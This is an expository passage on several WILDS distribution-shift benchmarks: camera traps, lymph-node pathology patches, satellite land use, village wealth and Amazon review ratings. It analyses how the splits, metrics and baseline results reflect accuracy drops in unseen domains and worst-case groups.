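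The 2018 experiment gives an idea of how much the decision to leave out the detector matters. When Beery and colleagues cropped the photographs to the animal, the error rate fell from 19.1% to 8.1% at familiar cameras and from 41.0% to 19.6% at new ones. The gap shrank from 22.0 points to 11.4, but the ratio of the error rate at new cameras to the rate at familiar ones rose from 2.2 to 2.4. So the backgrounds can't be the whole problem, and leaving out the detector accounts for only part of the drop in WILDS.

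A biologist who can't identify a dark shape in one photograph looks at the frames before and after it in the burst. WILDS scores each photograph separately, and its baseline doesn't use the other frames. In the 2018 experiment, taking the most confident prediction in each burst lowered the error rate at new cameras from 41.0% to 34.5% without any cropping.

A well-equipped conservation project would therefore do better than the baseline's 31.0. It might also avoid pure domain generalization by using the pipeline that Beery, Morris and Yang proposed in 2019, which combines a general animal detector with a classifier trained on a small set of labelled photographs from the new region. A project that can label a few local photographs should do so. The WILDS test applies to projects that can't, or that add cameras faster than anyone can label their pictures.

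Researchers were still working on the loss of accuracy at new camera locations in late 2025. In *D-GAP*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use unlabeled photographs from the target cameras and report a gain of 2.1 points over other general-purpose methods on the WILDS camera data.

### From slides to patches

The hospital data come from CAMELYON17, a contest in which teams graded the spread of breast cancer from slides of lymph nodes. Bandi, Geessink and colleagues (2018) describe it in *From detection of individual metastases to classification of lymph node status*. The contest data included 1,000 new slides from five Dutch centres. Annotators outlined every area of tumour by hand on ten slides from each centre, and WILDS uses only these 50 slides.

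A slide measures roughly 100,000 by 200,000 pixels, far too many for an ordinary network. The WILDS team shrank each slide to a quarter of its width and height and cut it into squares of 96 by 96 pixels, each a little under a tenth of a millimetre across. The label depends only on the central 32 by 32 pixels:

- A patch counts as tumour if at least one pixel in the centre lies inside an annotator's outline.
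- It counts as normal if the centre contains no tumour and at least 20% of it is normal tissue.
- The team discarded the rest, which are mostly blank glass.

The surrounding rim gives the model some context. At the edge of a tumour, the one-pixel rule makes the label depend on exactly where the annotator drew the line.

Of the 455,954 patches, the three training hospitals supply 302,436 for training and 33,560 for ID validation. The fourth hospital supplies 34,904 for OOD validation, and the fifth supplies 85,054 for the test. The ID patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, and neighbouring patches overlap because the team moved the cutting window by only 32 pixels at a time, so the model may have seen part of an ID patch during training. The ID score therefore measures accuracy on slides the model has trained on, which is an easier task than classifying a new patient's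 slide from a familiar hospital. The drop from the ID score to the test score combines the effects of new slides and a new hospital. When Koh and colleagues moved a single slide from the test hospital into training, accuracy on the other nine rose considerably, which suggests that the change of hospital causes a large part of the drop.

Most of a lymph node is normal even when cancer has reached it, so a model could score well on an unbalanced sample by always answering "normal". The team therefore kept nearly all the tumour patches and drew an equal number of normal ones for each hospital and split, which makes plain accuracy a reasonable measure.

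The forced balance hides the problem of false alarms. A model that is right on 90% of tumour patches and 90% of normal ones scores 90% on a balanced test. If only 100 of 10,000 patches contain tumour, its accuracy is still 90%, but it flags 90 tumour patches and 990 normal ones. Only one flag in twelve is correct, so a pathologist would soon stop looking at them.

The WILDS data also lacks the most common case in the clinic, a lymph node with no cancer anywhere, because all 50 of the outlined slides contain tumour cells. *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018) explains that the vast majority of such lymph nodes contain no cancer, so the organisers deliberately picked more of those that do.

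Large tumours also dominate the score, because they yield more patches. In 16 of the 50 slides, the only cancer is isolated tumour cells, meaning single cells or clusters no more than 0.2 millimetres wide, and those slides supply few tumour patches. In the contest, every team detected fewer than 40% of them. A model could miss nearly all of these cells and lose very little patch accuracy.

The reliability of the outlines is in some dispute. Litjens and colleagues report that a second person checked each annotation on the 50 slides, and that the annotators used another stain that makes tumour cells easier to see. Ling, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Comprehensive Benchmark for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis in Breast Cancer*, had pathologists recheck the whole Camelyon collection and found many of the outlines inaccurate. They removed 49 of the 1,399 slides, mostly because earlier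 treatment had altered the tissue or the image was out of focus. The 50 slides in WILDS come from the contest's training set of 500, which lost only 8 slides, so at most 8 of the WILDS slides were removed. The outlines on the others may still contain errors. Removing slides makes the labels cleaner but the test a little less realistic, because altered tissue and blurred scans also occur in real hospitals.

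### What changes from one hospital to the next

Pathologists colour tissue with two dyes. Hematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue, and eosin turns the rest various shades of pink. The exact shades depend on how each laboratory prepares its slides.

Scanners also differ. Bandi and colleagues scanned the slides from three of the centres (two in Nijmegen and one in Arnhem) on the same machine. Slides from Utrecht and Hengelo were scanned on two other makes. The hospital label in this dataset therefore combines differences in dyes, scanners and patients.

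Before WILDS existed, Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019) used the same 50 slides in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*. They trained a network only on patches from Radboud University Medical Center in Nijmegen and tested it on patches from the other four centres. They measured the AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a random tumour patch a higher score than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. The next table shows the mean AUC over five runs when they varied the training patches only by rotating and mirroring them.

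| Test centre | Scanner | AUC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canisius-Wilhelmina, Nijmegen | Same as in training | 0.811 | 0.009 |
| Rijnstate, Arnhem | Same as in training | 0.790 | 0.047 |
| Pathology East-Netherlands, Hengelo | Different | 0.563 | 0.309 |
| University Medical Center, Utrecht | Different | 0.406 | 0.375 |

Models did far better on data from the two centres that share the training scanner than on data from the two that don't, and the results varied much less between runs. With only two centres in each group, the difference could instead come from how the laboratories happen to stain their tissue. Still, it suggests that some of what people call stain variation may come from the scanner.

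Colour is the main cause either way. When Tellez and colleagues varied the stain colours slightly during training, the AUC rose to between 0.946 and 0.976 at all four centres. Varying only brightness, contrast and shape didn't help at Utrecht, where the AUC was 0.177 with a standard deviation of 0.047. In run after run, the network tended to score normal patches higher than tumour patches. It had apparently learned a colour cue that indicated the opposite class at the new hospital.

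### Ten seeds and one test hospital

For the WILDS baseline, Koh and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, another standard image network, from scratch with ERM. They trained it ten times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

| Patches | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation over ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| ID validation (training hospitals) | 93.2% | 5.2 |
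| OOD validation (fourth hospital) | 84.9% | 3.1 |
| OOD test (fifth hospital) | 70.3% | 6.4 |

The standard deviation measures how much individual runs differ. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one run in three will score below 63.9% or above 76.7% at the test hospital, so a developer who trains only once may get a model in either range.

The standard error describes how precisely the ten runs pin down their mean. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs:

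6.4 / √10 ≈ 2.0 points

A 95% confidence interval for the mean then runs from about 66% to 75%. If two methods both vary this much and each has ten runs, their averages must differ by about 6 points before the difference is clearly more than luck. With three runs each, the usual number in WILDS, they must differ by more than 14 points. The team therefore asks for ten seeds on this dataset.

More seeds can't make up for having only one test hospital. The standard error measures only variation between training runs. With a thousand runs it would shrink to 0.2 points, but the result would still describe ten slides from one hospital. Accuracy is 14.6 points higher at the validation hospital, but Koh and colleagues stopped each training run at the point where it did best on that hospital's patches, which raises the score and makes it look less variable. Because results at the two hospitals differ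 this much, a developer can predict little from them about accuracy at a sixth.

A developer also can't simply keep the good runs. Some seeds produced models that did well everywhere, but accuracy at the validation hospital didn't reliably identify them. Koh and colleagues call this a subtle failure mode, in which good models exist but a developer can't pick them out using the training or validation data.

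The choice of validation set also affects the size of the drop. When the team chose settings and stopping points with ID patches instead, accuracy rose from the familiar 93.2% to 98.7% at the training hospitals, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and fell from 70.3% to 65.8% at the test hospital. The drop grew from 22.9 points to 32.9, partly because the network can do better than 93.2% at the training hospitals. Tuning on the fourth hospital gave 4.5 points more at the fifth, but a clear difference requires 6, so it isn't certain that this tuning helps.

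Later results are higher but often still vary widely. *Causally Guided Gaussian Perturbations for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Medical Imaging* (Pei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) quotes results for four older methods that average between 71.1% and 76.1% at the test hospital, with standard deviations from 6.5 to 9.3. The paper's own method, which adds noise to the parts of the image that seem irrelevant to the diagnosis, reaches about 81% to 82%, with standard deviations from 1.6 to 3.5.

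Pei and colleagues also call the fourth hospital "in-domain", although their model never trains on it. In WILDS terms, both the fourth and fifth hospitals are OOD. Their best version scores 82.1% at the fourth and 81.9% at the fifth, but this small gap doesn't measure the full effect of the shift because the comparison leaves out performance at the training hospitals.

### How realistic is the hospital test?

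The basic situation is realistic, since companies and researchers do train medical models on data from a few hospitals and hope to use them in many. The accepted way to check such a model is to test it at a hospital that supplied no training data. The CAMELYON17 contest didn't do this. Its training and test sets both included slides from all five centres. WILDS made the hospital split stricter but dropped the contest's medical task.

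That task was to grade how far the cancer had spread in a patient, given five slides. It was somewhat artificial too, because the organisers assembled each "patient" from slides of five different people at the same centre. But treatment depends on a judgement about the whole case, and patch accuracy doesn't show how often a model would get that judgement right. Under the usual rule, a slide is positive if any patch on it is. A slide contains thousands of patches, so a model with a false-alarm rate of 1% would call almost every healthy slide cancerous. But a model that missed half the patches in a large tumour would still classify the slide correctly. So a patch accuracy of 70.3% doesn't mean the model would misdiagnose three patients in ten.

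The choice of test hospital is harder to defend as realistic. Koh and colleagues picked the one whose patches looked most distinctive, and they acknowledge that the choice can significantly affect the results. A hard case is worth testing because a vendor can't know in advance which customer will have unusual slides, but it doesn't show how a model does at a typical new hospital. Holding out each of the five hospitals in turn would have given five scores and some idea of their spread, but would have taken five times as much computing. Even then, the results wouldn't show what happens when a model moves to a country with different patients and laboratory practices, because all five hospitals are Dutch.

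Koh and colleagues defend the dataset as a controlled testbed for general-purpose methods. Specialists already know that colour is the main difference between these hospitals' slides, and they have colour-specific remedies that work well on them. Koh and colleagues wanted to test whether a method not designed around dyes could learn to ignore them from three hospitals' examples. They therefore set up one leaderboard track that bans colour-specific techniques and requires training from scratch, and another that allows both those techniques and pretrained models.

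This is a fair defence of the dataset as a way to compare training methods, since a known cause makes it easier to tell whether a method has solved the problem or just got lucky. But the baseline's 70.3% is a limited guide to how well a hospital's classifier would work, because the model was trained under the first track's restrictions, which a hospital would have no reason to accept.

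## Holding out later years and whole countries in satellite imagery

Like the WILDS datasets that test models on new cameras and hospitals, the two satellite datasets test models on unseen domains, but they also score the group on which the model does worst. FMoW-WILDS tests a land-use classifier on images from later years and reports its score in the worst of five world regions. PovertyMap-WILDS tests a model that predicts village wealth on African countries not seen in training and reports the lower of its urban and rural scores. On both datasets, the overall score falls modestly, but the score for one group falls much further.

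### Building a test from dated images

In *Functional Map of the World*, Christie, Fendley and colleagues (2017) collected more than a million satellite images from 207 countries. They took candidate places from maps made by volunteers and asked online workers to confirm from the image that, say, a hospital was there. They threw out about 30% of the candidate images because of cloud, and a more trusted group of workers then drew a box around each building or plot. To spread the places out, they removed those too close to others (typically within 500 metres) and capped the number of places in categories that were distributed very unevenly around the world.

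The dataset still has some geographic bias. Most of the barns are in Europe, because that is where the volunteers had tagged them. The maps showed 1,938 possible wind farms in the United States, but few got into the dataset, probably because workers couldn't make out thin towers from directly above.

WILDS uses the colour version of these images, shrinks each one to 224 by 224 pixels, and has the model choose among 62 categories of building or land use. The team divided the images by date:

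- Training: 76,863 images from 2002–2013.
- ID validation: 11,483 images from 2002–2013.
- ID test: 11,327 images from 2002–2013.
- OOD validation: 19,915 images from 2013–2016.
- OOD test: 22,108 images from 2016–2018.

The years shared between sets are cut-off points, so training images date from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards. The five sets total 141,696 images. The WILDS paper's larger count of 523,846 covers every colour image in the source collection.

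The training, validation and test data have no places in common, so a model can't succeed by memorizing a particular airport. The ID and OOD test sets, however, may include the same places photographed on different dates. All five regions (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania) appear in every set.

### The fall in Africa

For the 2021 baseline, Koh and colleagues used ERM to fine-tune an ImageNet-pretrained DenseNet-121 on the early images. Averaged over three runs, its accuracy was 59.7% on held-out places from the training years and 53.0% on the later years, a drop of 6.7 points. On images from 2017, the last year in the data, it was 48.1%. Accuracy also varied widely between regions.

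| Region | ID test (before 2013) | OOD test (2016 onwards) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% | −3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% | −2.8 |
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% | −36.8 |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% | −5.7 |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% | −10.8 |

Africa goes from the second-best region to by far the worst, and accuracy there more than halves. The official worst-region score falls 26.0 points, from 58.3% to 32.3%, but this understates the decline in Africa. The worst region in the training years was usually Europe, so the official drop compares Europe before 2013 with Africa after 2016.

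This is hard to see in the average because few of the test images are from Africa. Accuracy is between 55% and 60% in each of the other four regions, so an overall accuracy of 53.0% implies that about a tenth of the test images are African.

Checking the model region by region before using it would have revealed no problem, because on held-out places from the training years it did better in Africa than in Europe, Asia and the Americas. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) uses FMoW-WILDS to test a diagnostic that measures worst-case performance on data from the training years, before any later images are available. Such a diagnostic would also have given no warning if it looked only at continents. The rule that the worst domain sets a ceiling on error doesn't help either, because each domain in FMoW-WILDS is a combination of year and region, and nobody had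 measured the error for Africa in 2017.

Average accuracy was 61.2% on the ID validation images and 59.5% on the OOD validation images from 2013–2016, but worst-region accuracy fell from 59.2% to 48.9%. A developer who checked accuracy by region on the later images would have noticed the problem, but not how large it would become, since worst-region accuracy fell another 16.6 points by the test period.

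### Why Africa and not Oceania?

Koh and colleagues conclude that a large gap between regions appears only when time shifts as well. The model did not do badly in any region in the training years, so the small number of African images was not enough to cause the failure. Worst-region accuracy rises to 48.6% when the training set includes some later images, so the later African images are not impossible to classify. The two shifts compound each other, since accuracy falls by 3 points in Europe and 37 in Africa over the same few years.

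Oceania also has few training images. In Koh and colleagues' results, it loses 10.8 points, more than Europe, Asia or the Americas, but still scores highest. They nevertheless describe it as suffering no drop, and suggest that its buildings and roads resemble those of regions with plenty of data.

The country counts that Christie and colleagues published make this plausible. In their full collection, Australia and New Zealand supply about 97% of Oceania's image sequences (a sequence is one place photographed on one or more dates), and Papua New Guinea has a single sequence. Africa's sequences come from a wider mix of countries. Algeria, Egypt, South Africa and Libya supply more than half of them, while Ethiopia has 58 and Rwanda 7, compared with 18,750 for the United States. A model can learn a lot about Australian suburbs from images of American ones, but it has far fewer images of places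 that resemble an Ethiopian town.

Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *OT on the Map*, tested the role of similarity between places more directly. They took 25 countries with many images in FMoW-WILDS and ignored the dates. For each pair of countries, they trained one model on the first country and another on the second, then compared the two models' accuracy on the second. They then tested how well different measures of distance between countries ranked the losses in accuracy. Geographic distance did poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.24 (1 would be a perfect ranking). Differences between the images reached 0.46. The best measure, at 0.65, used GeoCLIP, a model trained on geotagged Flickr photographs to turn a pair of coordinates into a description of the place.

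These results support the idea that a model's performance in a place depends on whether that place resembles the training data. They also show that a change in geography can lower performance even without a change in time, if the model has never seen the country. The regional gap in FMoW-WILDS depends on time partly because the training set already includes every region. But a selection of 25 countries worldwide must leave out most African countries, so the study alone can't explain the African result.

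One of several causes Koh and colleagues discuss for the fall is the different mix of categories in African images. A classifier tends to favour the categories that were common in training, so an unusual mix can lower its accuracy. But this should have hurt just as much before 2013, when accuracy in Africa was 69.1%. For the mix to explain the fall, it must have changed within Africa between the two periods. Koh and colleagues found no comparably large change between early and late images across the whole dataset. Africa is such a small part of the dataset that this comparison could easily miss a change there, so the explanation remains untested.

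They also suggest that Africa may have changed faster on the ground between 2002 and 2018. This would account for the timing, but they offer no direct evidence for it. Another possibility is that the later African images come from different countries or different kinds of town. The split uses the same regions in each period, but not necessarily the same countries.

The data might show whether accuracy fell because the places (or the way satellites photographed them) changed, or because the later images cover a different sample of places. The first and last images of a place are 3.8 years apart on average, so some places should have images from both before 2013 and after 2016. If accuracy fell at those places too, the first explanation would be right, and otherwise the second would be. Africa may have too few such places for a firm answer.

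New satellites are a weaker explanation for the drop in accuracy. WorldView-3 began supplying images in 2014, but Koh and colleagues found that accuracy declined gradually, with no sharp drop when it arrived. A gradual switch to new satellites could also produce a gradual decline, so this doesn't rule them out. But the satellites photograph every continent, so a new camera alone can't explain why accuracy fell by ten times as many points in Africa as in Asia.

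Cai and colleagues' DISDE analysis pooled all the regions and traced most of the overall drop in performance to changed image features. Running it on the African images alone, if there are enough of them, would help show whether the same is true there.

### Results since 2021

Ordinary image networks are also weak in the worst region. In *Chaos Is a LADDER*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 with ERM five times and got an overall accuracy of 46.7% and a worst-region accuracy of 30.7%. Their own method, which gives more weight to training years that resemble the test images, raised overall accuracy to 50.2% but worst-region accuracy only to 31.5%, a gain of 0.8 points that is smaller than the spread between runs. They note that the official evaluation leaves images with the region label "Other" out of the worst-region score.

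Crasto and Rolf (2025), in *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, report much higher accuracy than the 2021 results, with an ERM baseline that reaches 67.1% on average and 47.6% in the worst region. Since this is still plain ERM, the improvement must come from the network, its earlier training or the training settings. The gap between the average and the worst region barely narrowed, from 20.7 points in 2021 to 19.5.

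Their best method narrows the gap to 10.8 points, with 66.6% accuracy on average and 55.8% in the worst region. It gives the model the coordinates of each image, which a satellite operator always knows. The model has a separate classifier for each continent and weights their outputs using GeoCLIP's description of the place. It could then classify an image from North Africa partly with what it learned from Asia or southern Europe. Average accuracy is only half a point lower than with ERM, while accuracy in the worst region is 8.2 points higher.

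### Measuring wealth from above

The second dataset is meant to address a shortage of surveys. In most African countries, at least four years pass between national surveys of household wealth or spending. Yeh, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being*, estimate that a given African household will be surveyed less than once in a thousand years. A national survey costs one to two million dollars, whereas satellite images of every village are available for free. A model trained on surveyed countries could use these images to estimate wealth in the others.

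Yeh and colleagues built the dataset from 43 surveys conducted in 23 countries between 2009 and 2016. Households reported how many rooms they had, whether they had electricity, what kind of floor, toilet and water supply they had, and whether they owned a phone, radio, television, car or motorbike. The researchers combined each household's answers into one number, the first principal component, which is the weighted sum that captures the most variation between households. They averaged this number within each of 19,669 villages or urban neighbourhoods.

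The index uses the same weights everywhere, so a motorbike counts equally in every country. This assumption is questionable when comparing countries. Yeh and colleagues checked it by building other versions of the index, including one with separate weights for each country. These versions shared between 80% and 98% of their variation with the original, so the choice of weights probably doesn't cause most of a model's errors.

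Each village has an image with eight channels. Seven come from the Landsat satellites and cover visible colours, infrared and heat. The eighth is the brightness of lights at night. The image covers a square 6.72 kilometres on a side, and each pixel covers 30 by 30 metres, which is too coarse to show a single house.

With so few countries, the result could easily depend on which ones are used for testing. WILDS therefore uses five splits, called folds. In each fold, a model trains on about 10,000 images from 13 or 14 countries, and the OOD validation and test sets each have about 4,000 images from four or five other countries. Another 2,000 or so images from the training countries are used for ID validation and testing. The reported score is the average over the five folds.

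### What the overall correlation hides

PovertyMap-WILDS uses Pearson's correlation coefficient r, the usual measure in this field:

r = covariance of predicted and actual wealth / (standard deviation of predictions × standard deviation of actual wealth)

It equals 1 when the predictions and the true values lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation between them. These are the 2021 results for a ResNet-18 that the team trained with ERM:

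| Villages scored | ID test | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Urban | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Rural | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Lower of urban and rural | 0.57 | 0.45 |

The official score is 0.45. It is slightly below the rural average because WILDS takes the lower of the two values in each fold before averaging.

When the model is tested on unseen countries, r falls by only 0.04 over all villages (first row), but by 0.12, three times as much, within the worse group. Squaring r gives the share of variation that a straight-line fit to the predictions accounts for. In unseen countries, this share is about 61% over all villages but only about 20% within the worse group.

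An invented example shows how the two can be so far apart. Suppose half the places are urban and half rural. Urban places have an average wealth of +1 and rural ones −1, and within each group wealth varies with a standard deviation of 0.8. A model that can only tell town from country predicts +1 for every urban place and −1 for every rural one. Its predictions have a standard deviation of 1, and so does the part of actual wealth that they capture. The overall correlation is

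r = 1 / √(1² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.78

This hypothetical model matches the WILDS baseline's score even though it can't distinguish one village from another. The real baseline does better than that, with correlations well above zero among urban areas and among rural areas. But the contrast between town and country is strong in the real data too. Average urban wealth is positive in all 23 countries, and average rural wealth is negative in most of them. An aid agency already knows which places are towns, so it needs the model to pick up differences within each group.

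Correlation depends on how much true wealth varies, and wealth varies less among villages than among villages and towns together, so errors of the same size produce a lower r within the rural group. The gap between 0.78 overall and 0.46 for rural places therefore doesn't prove that the model makes larger errors in the countryside. The drop from 0.57 in familiar countries to 0.46 in new ones is better evidence that the shift harms performance, because both figures are for rural places.

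### The same roof in another country

In Kenya and Uganda, earlier researchers used roofs to tell poor households from wealthier ones, since the poor tended to have thatch and the better-off metal. Koh and colleagues point out that in another country a metal roof may be a sign of poverty. A model that learned in Kenya to associate metal with wealth would then overestimate the wealth of the poorest villages in that other country. More images from Kenya wouldn't correct this, because the relation between roofs and wealth differs between the two countries. Green fields raise the same problem, since crop health depends on climate and what farmers plant, as well as on their wealth.

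The roof example is only an illustration. Landsat's resolution is too coarse to show individual roofs, so a model could at best pick up the overall brightness or colour of a settlement, and Koh and colleagues didn't test which features fail to carry over. When they trained a model without the night-lights channel, its correlation in unseen countries fell by 0.04 overall and 0.06 in rural areas. This suggests that the channel helps even in the countryside, where Koh and colleagues had suspected it might be a poor guide because many villages are equally dark.

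Location seems to supply some of the missing context. On PovertyMap-WILDS, the best method of Crasto and Rolf raises the official score from 0.45 to 0.57 and the overall correlation from 0.78 to 0.82, which are the scores the 2021 baseline got in the countries it was trained on. The method uses GeoCLIP, which learned from photographs taken around the world, so the test countries may not be entirely new to it. A simpler version that learned about locations only from the training countries reached an official score of 0.52. Nearby villages tend to have similar wealth, so data from across the border can improve predictions even for a country without surveys.

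### Moved villages and overlapping images

To protect respondents, the survey programme shifts the coordinates it publishes in a random direction, by up to 2 kilometres for urban places and up to 10 for rural ones. An urban neighbourhood always stays within its image. A rural village shifted by more than 4.75 kilometres, half the diagonal of the square image, falls outside it, so the model has to predict the village's wealth from an image of somewhere else. According to Koh and colleagues, the image contains the right place most of the time.

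Yeh and colleagues estimated how much the false coordinates hurt the model by shifting the villages' coordinates even further, measuring how much worse the model became, and extrapolating back to no shift at all. They concluded that the false coordinates lower the share of explained variation by about 7 percentage points. Rural coordinates are shifted furthest, so this probably explains some of the difference between the rural and urban scores. Coordinates are shifted in both familiar and new countries, so the shifts can't explain much of the drop in performance between them.

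The ID score is also biased. WILDS picks the ID test villages at random from the training countries, so a test village's image may overlap with that of a training village a few kilometres away. The model can then do well partly by remembering the area. Yeh and colleagues prevented such overlap between training and test images, and Koh and colleagues attribute their much larger drop to this difference in splitting. They defend random splitting by arguing that, as surveys cover more of a country, remembering surveyed areas becomes a sensible way to predict the rest. That is fair for a densely surveyed country, but for one with a few scattered surveys, 0.57 is probably too optimistic, and the true drop from moving to a new country is smaller than 0.12.

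Unlike on most WILDS datasets, the standard deviations in PovertyMap-WILDS measure the spread over five folds, with one training run each. The official score's standard deviation of 0.06 mostly reflects that some countries are harder than others. If one method beat another by 0.02 in every fold, the difference would look like luck next to 0.06, despite being consistent. Methods should therefore be compared fold by fold. However, with only one run per fold, the benchmark doesn't show how much of a difference comes from the random seed.

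### From a good correlation to a good decision

An aid programme usually has a cut-off, and correlation is a poor measure of mistakes near it. If a model rates every village in a country as one unit richer than it is, its correlation within that country doesn't change, but many poor villages end up above the cut-off. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends also reporting the typical size of the errors and mapping where the model is least certain. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) warns that a model can explain more than 75% of the variation in wealth and still make errors too large for deciding who gets aid.

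Yeh and colleagues tested such a decision with their own model, which explained about 70% of the variation in village wealth in countries it hadn't trained on. If a programme served every village below the median wealth, the model would make the right decision for 81% of villages, compared with 50% by guessing, and the rest would wrongly receive aid or wrongly miss out. Its true accuracy may be somewhat higher, because the surveys used to judge it also contain errors.

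*Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) found that an uncorrected satellite model overestimates the wealth of poor regions and underestimates that of rich ones. Training to minimize squared error encourages this. When an image is consistent with several levels of wealth, predicting their average gives the lowest expected squared error, which pulls predictions for the extremes towards the middle. Correlation can't detect this shrinkage, since predictions that are exactly half the true values still have an r of 1. One of the statistical corrections the paper tested removed almost all of the shrinkage in regions with at least 100 surveyed places.

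Poverty maps are also less accurate for places that differ from their surroundings. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) ranked small administrative areas in Sri Lanka by how far their wealth differed from that of their eight nearest neighbours. The average error was around 0.50 to 0.55 for areas that resembled their neighbours and about 0.80 for those that differed most. A poor district beside a rich one is therefore especially likely to be rated wrongly, even when the map's broad pattern looks right.

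PovertyMap-WILDS doesn't test whether a wealth model also becomes less accurate over time, because its folds separate the surveys by country and not by date, even though they span eight years. Yeh and colleagues found changes over time much harder to predict than differences between places. Their models explained only 15% to 17% of the change in wealth at individual villages, partly because the changes were small compared with the noise in the surveys. Night lights alone, which work well for comparing places, explained less than 1%. A government that uses an old model in a country without recent surveys is applying it to a new place and a new date together, and that kind of combination greatly reduced accuracy in FMoW-WILDS.

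## Holding out reviewers in product reviews

Amazon-WILDS treats each reviewer as a domain. The model reads a product review and predicts the star rating, from 1 to 5, that the reviewer gave. Like the satellite datasets, Amazon-WILDS tests models on unseen domains and scores them on domains where they perform poorly. In 2021, an ERM baseline predicted 71.9% of ratings correctly for reviewers absent from training, but only 53.8% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. The gap is almost as large among reviewers the model trained on, so it mostly reflects differences between reviewers, not whether they are new to the model.

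As Sagawa and colleagues point out, Amazon reviews always come with a rating, so nobody needs a model to predict it. The dataset represents applications where people write opinions without scoring them, or where one model serves many users.

### Choosing the reviewers

The reviews come from a public collection that Ni, Li and McAuley released in 2019. Koh and colleagues removed reviews without text, duplicates and reviews longer than 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). They then kept the largest set in which every reviewer and every product has at least 30 reviews. Finally, they dropped reviews containing HTML and reviews with repeated text, whether from one person or several, since repeats don't test the model on anything new.

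From the people who still had at least 150 reviews, the team drew reviewers at random:

- Training: 245,502 reviews from 1,252 reviewers.
- ID validation: 46,950 other reviews from 626 of the training reviewers.
- ID test: 46,950 other reviews from the remaining 626.
- OOD validation: 100,050 reviews from 1,334 new reviewers.
- OOD test: 100,050 reviews from another 1,334.

The dataset has 539,502 reviews from 3,920 people. The main text of the WILDS paper gives 5,008 training reviewers, which seems to come from an earlier version of the dataset. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) used that version, which had 1.4 million reviews from 7,676 people, 5,008 of them in training. Scores on the earlier version aren't comparable with the ones here. The WILDS paper's other count, 2,586, is the sum of 1,252 and 1,334, so it probably leaves out one of the two groups of new reviewers.

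Each person supplies exactly 75 reviews to a validation or test set, and each training reviewer supplies at least 75 more for training (196 on average). Because each person in an evaluation set contributes the same number of reviews, an average over reviews is also an average over people. But the minimum of 150 reviews restricts the dataset to very active reviewers, so the results may not apply to customers who write only a single review.

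### Accuracy at the 10th percentile

The official WILDS score is the 10th percentile of the model's accuracy on each of the 1,334 test reviewers, so for about 133 of them the model's accuracy is at or below the score.

The metric comes from federated learning, in which phones or other devices train a shared model while each device keeps its own data. *LEAF* (Caldas, Duddu and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark for this kind of training, introduced scores at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of devices. *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (Li, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019) explains that an average isn't enough because it guarantees nothing to any particular device. It also argues that equal accuracy on every device is the wrong goal, because the data differ too much between devices.

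The 10th percentile is a compromise between the average and the worst case. The baseline's accuracy on individual reviewers ranged from 12.0% to 100%, so a worst-case score would have depended on one person, for whom the model got 9 of 75 ratings right. However, a model could get worse for the bottom 5% of reviewers without any change in its 10th-percentile score.

The score is also coarse, because each person has only 75 reviews and one more correct prediction raises that person's accuracy by 1.33 points. The baseline's 53.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 over three runs, would result if the 10th-percentile reviewer had 40 correct predictions in two runs and 41 in the other. A method that had 40 in all three runs would score 53.3%. A half-point difference between two methods may therefore come from one more correct prediction for the 10th-percentile reviewer in one run.

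Accuracy also ignores the size of an error. It counts a prediction of four stars for a five-star review as just as wrong as a prediction of one star. Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Multilingual Amazon Reviews Corpus*, recommend using the mean absolute error instead, which is the average number of stars by which predictions are off. If most errors for the reviewers near the bottom are off by only one star, the 53.8% accuracy understates how well the model would work in many applications.

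### How much chance contributes

Some reviewers would score below average even if all were equally easy to predict, because 75 reviews is a small sample. Suppose the model has a 71.9% chance of being right on any review by anyone. The standard deviation of a reviewer's measured accuracy is then

√(0.719 × 0.281 / 75) ≈ 0.052, or 5.2 points

On a bell curve, the 10th percentile lies 1.28 standard deviations below the mean:

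71.9 − 1.28 × 5.2 ≈ 65.2%

Koh and colleagues used the binomial distribution to calculate that chance alone would put accuracy for the 10th percentile reviewer at 65.4%, about 6.5 points below the average. The actual gap is 18.1 points, so reviewers do differ in how predictable they are.

It is tempting to subtract and conclude that 6.5 of the 18.1 points are noise, but this exaggerates the effect of chance. When two independent sources of variation combine, their squared standard deviations add, not the standard deviations themselves. If measured accuracies roughly follow a bell curve, a gap of 18.1 points implies a standard deviation of 18.1 / 1.28 ≈ 14.1 points. Taking out the sampling noise leaves

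√(14.1² − 5.2²) ≈ 13.1 points

and a gap of 1.28 × 13.1 ≈ 16.8 points. So if every reviewer had written thousands of reviews, the gap would probably still be about 17 points. This is only a rough estimate, since the real accuracies don't follow a perfect bell curve.

### Familiar and new reviewers

Koh and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and chose its settings on the OOD validation reviewers. These were the results with ERM:

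| Reviews | Average accuracy | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| ID validation | 75.7% | 58.7% |
| OOD validation | 72.7% | 55.2% |
| ID test | 74.7% | 57.3% |
| OOD test | 71.9% | 53.8% |

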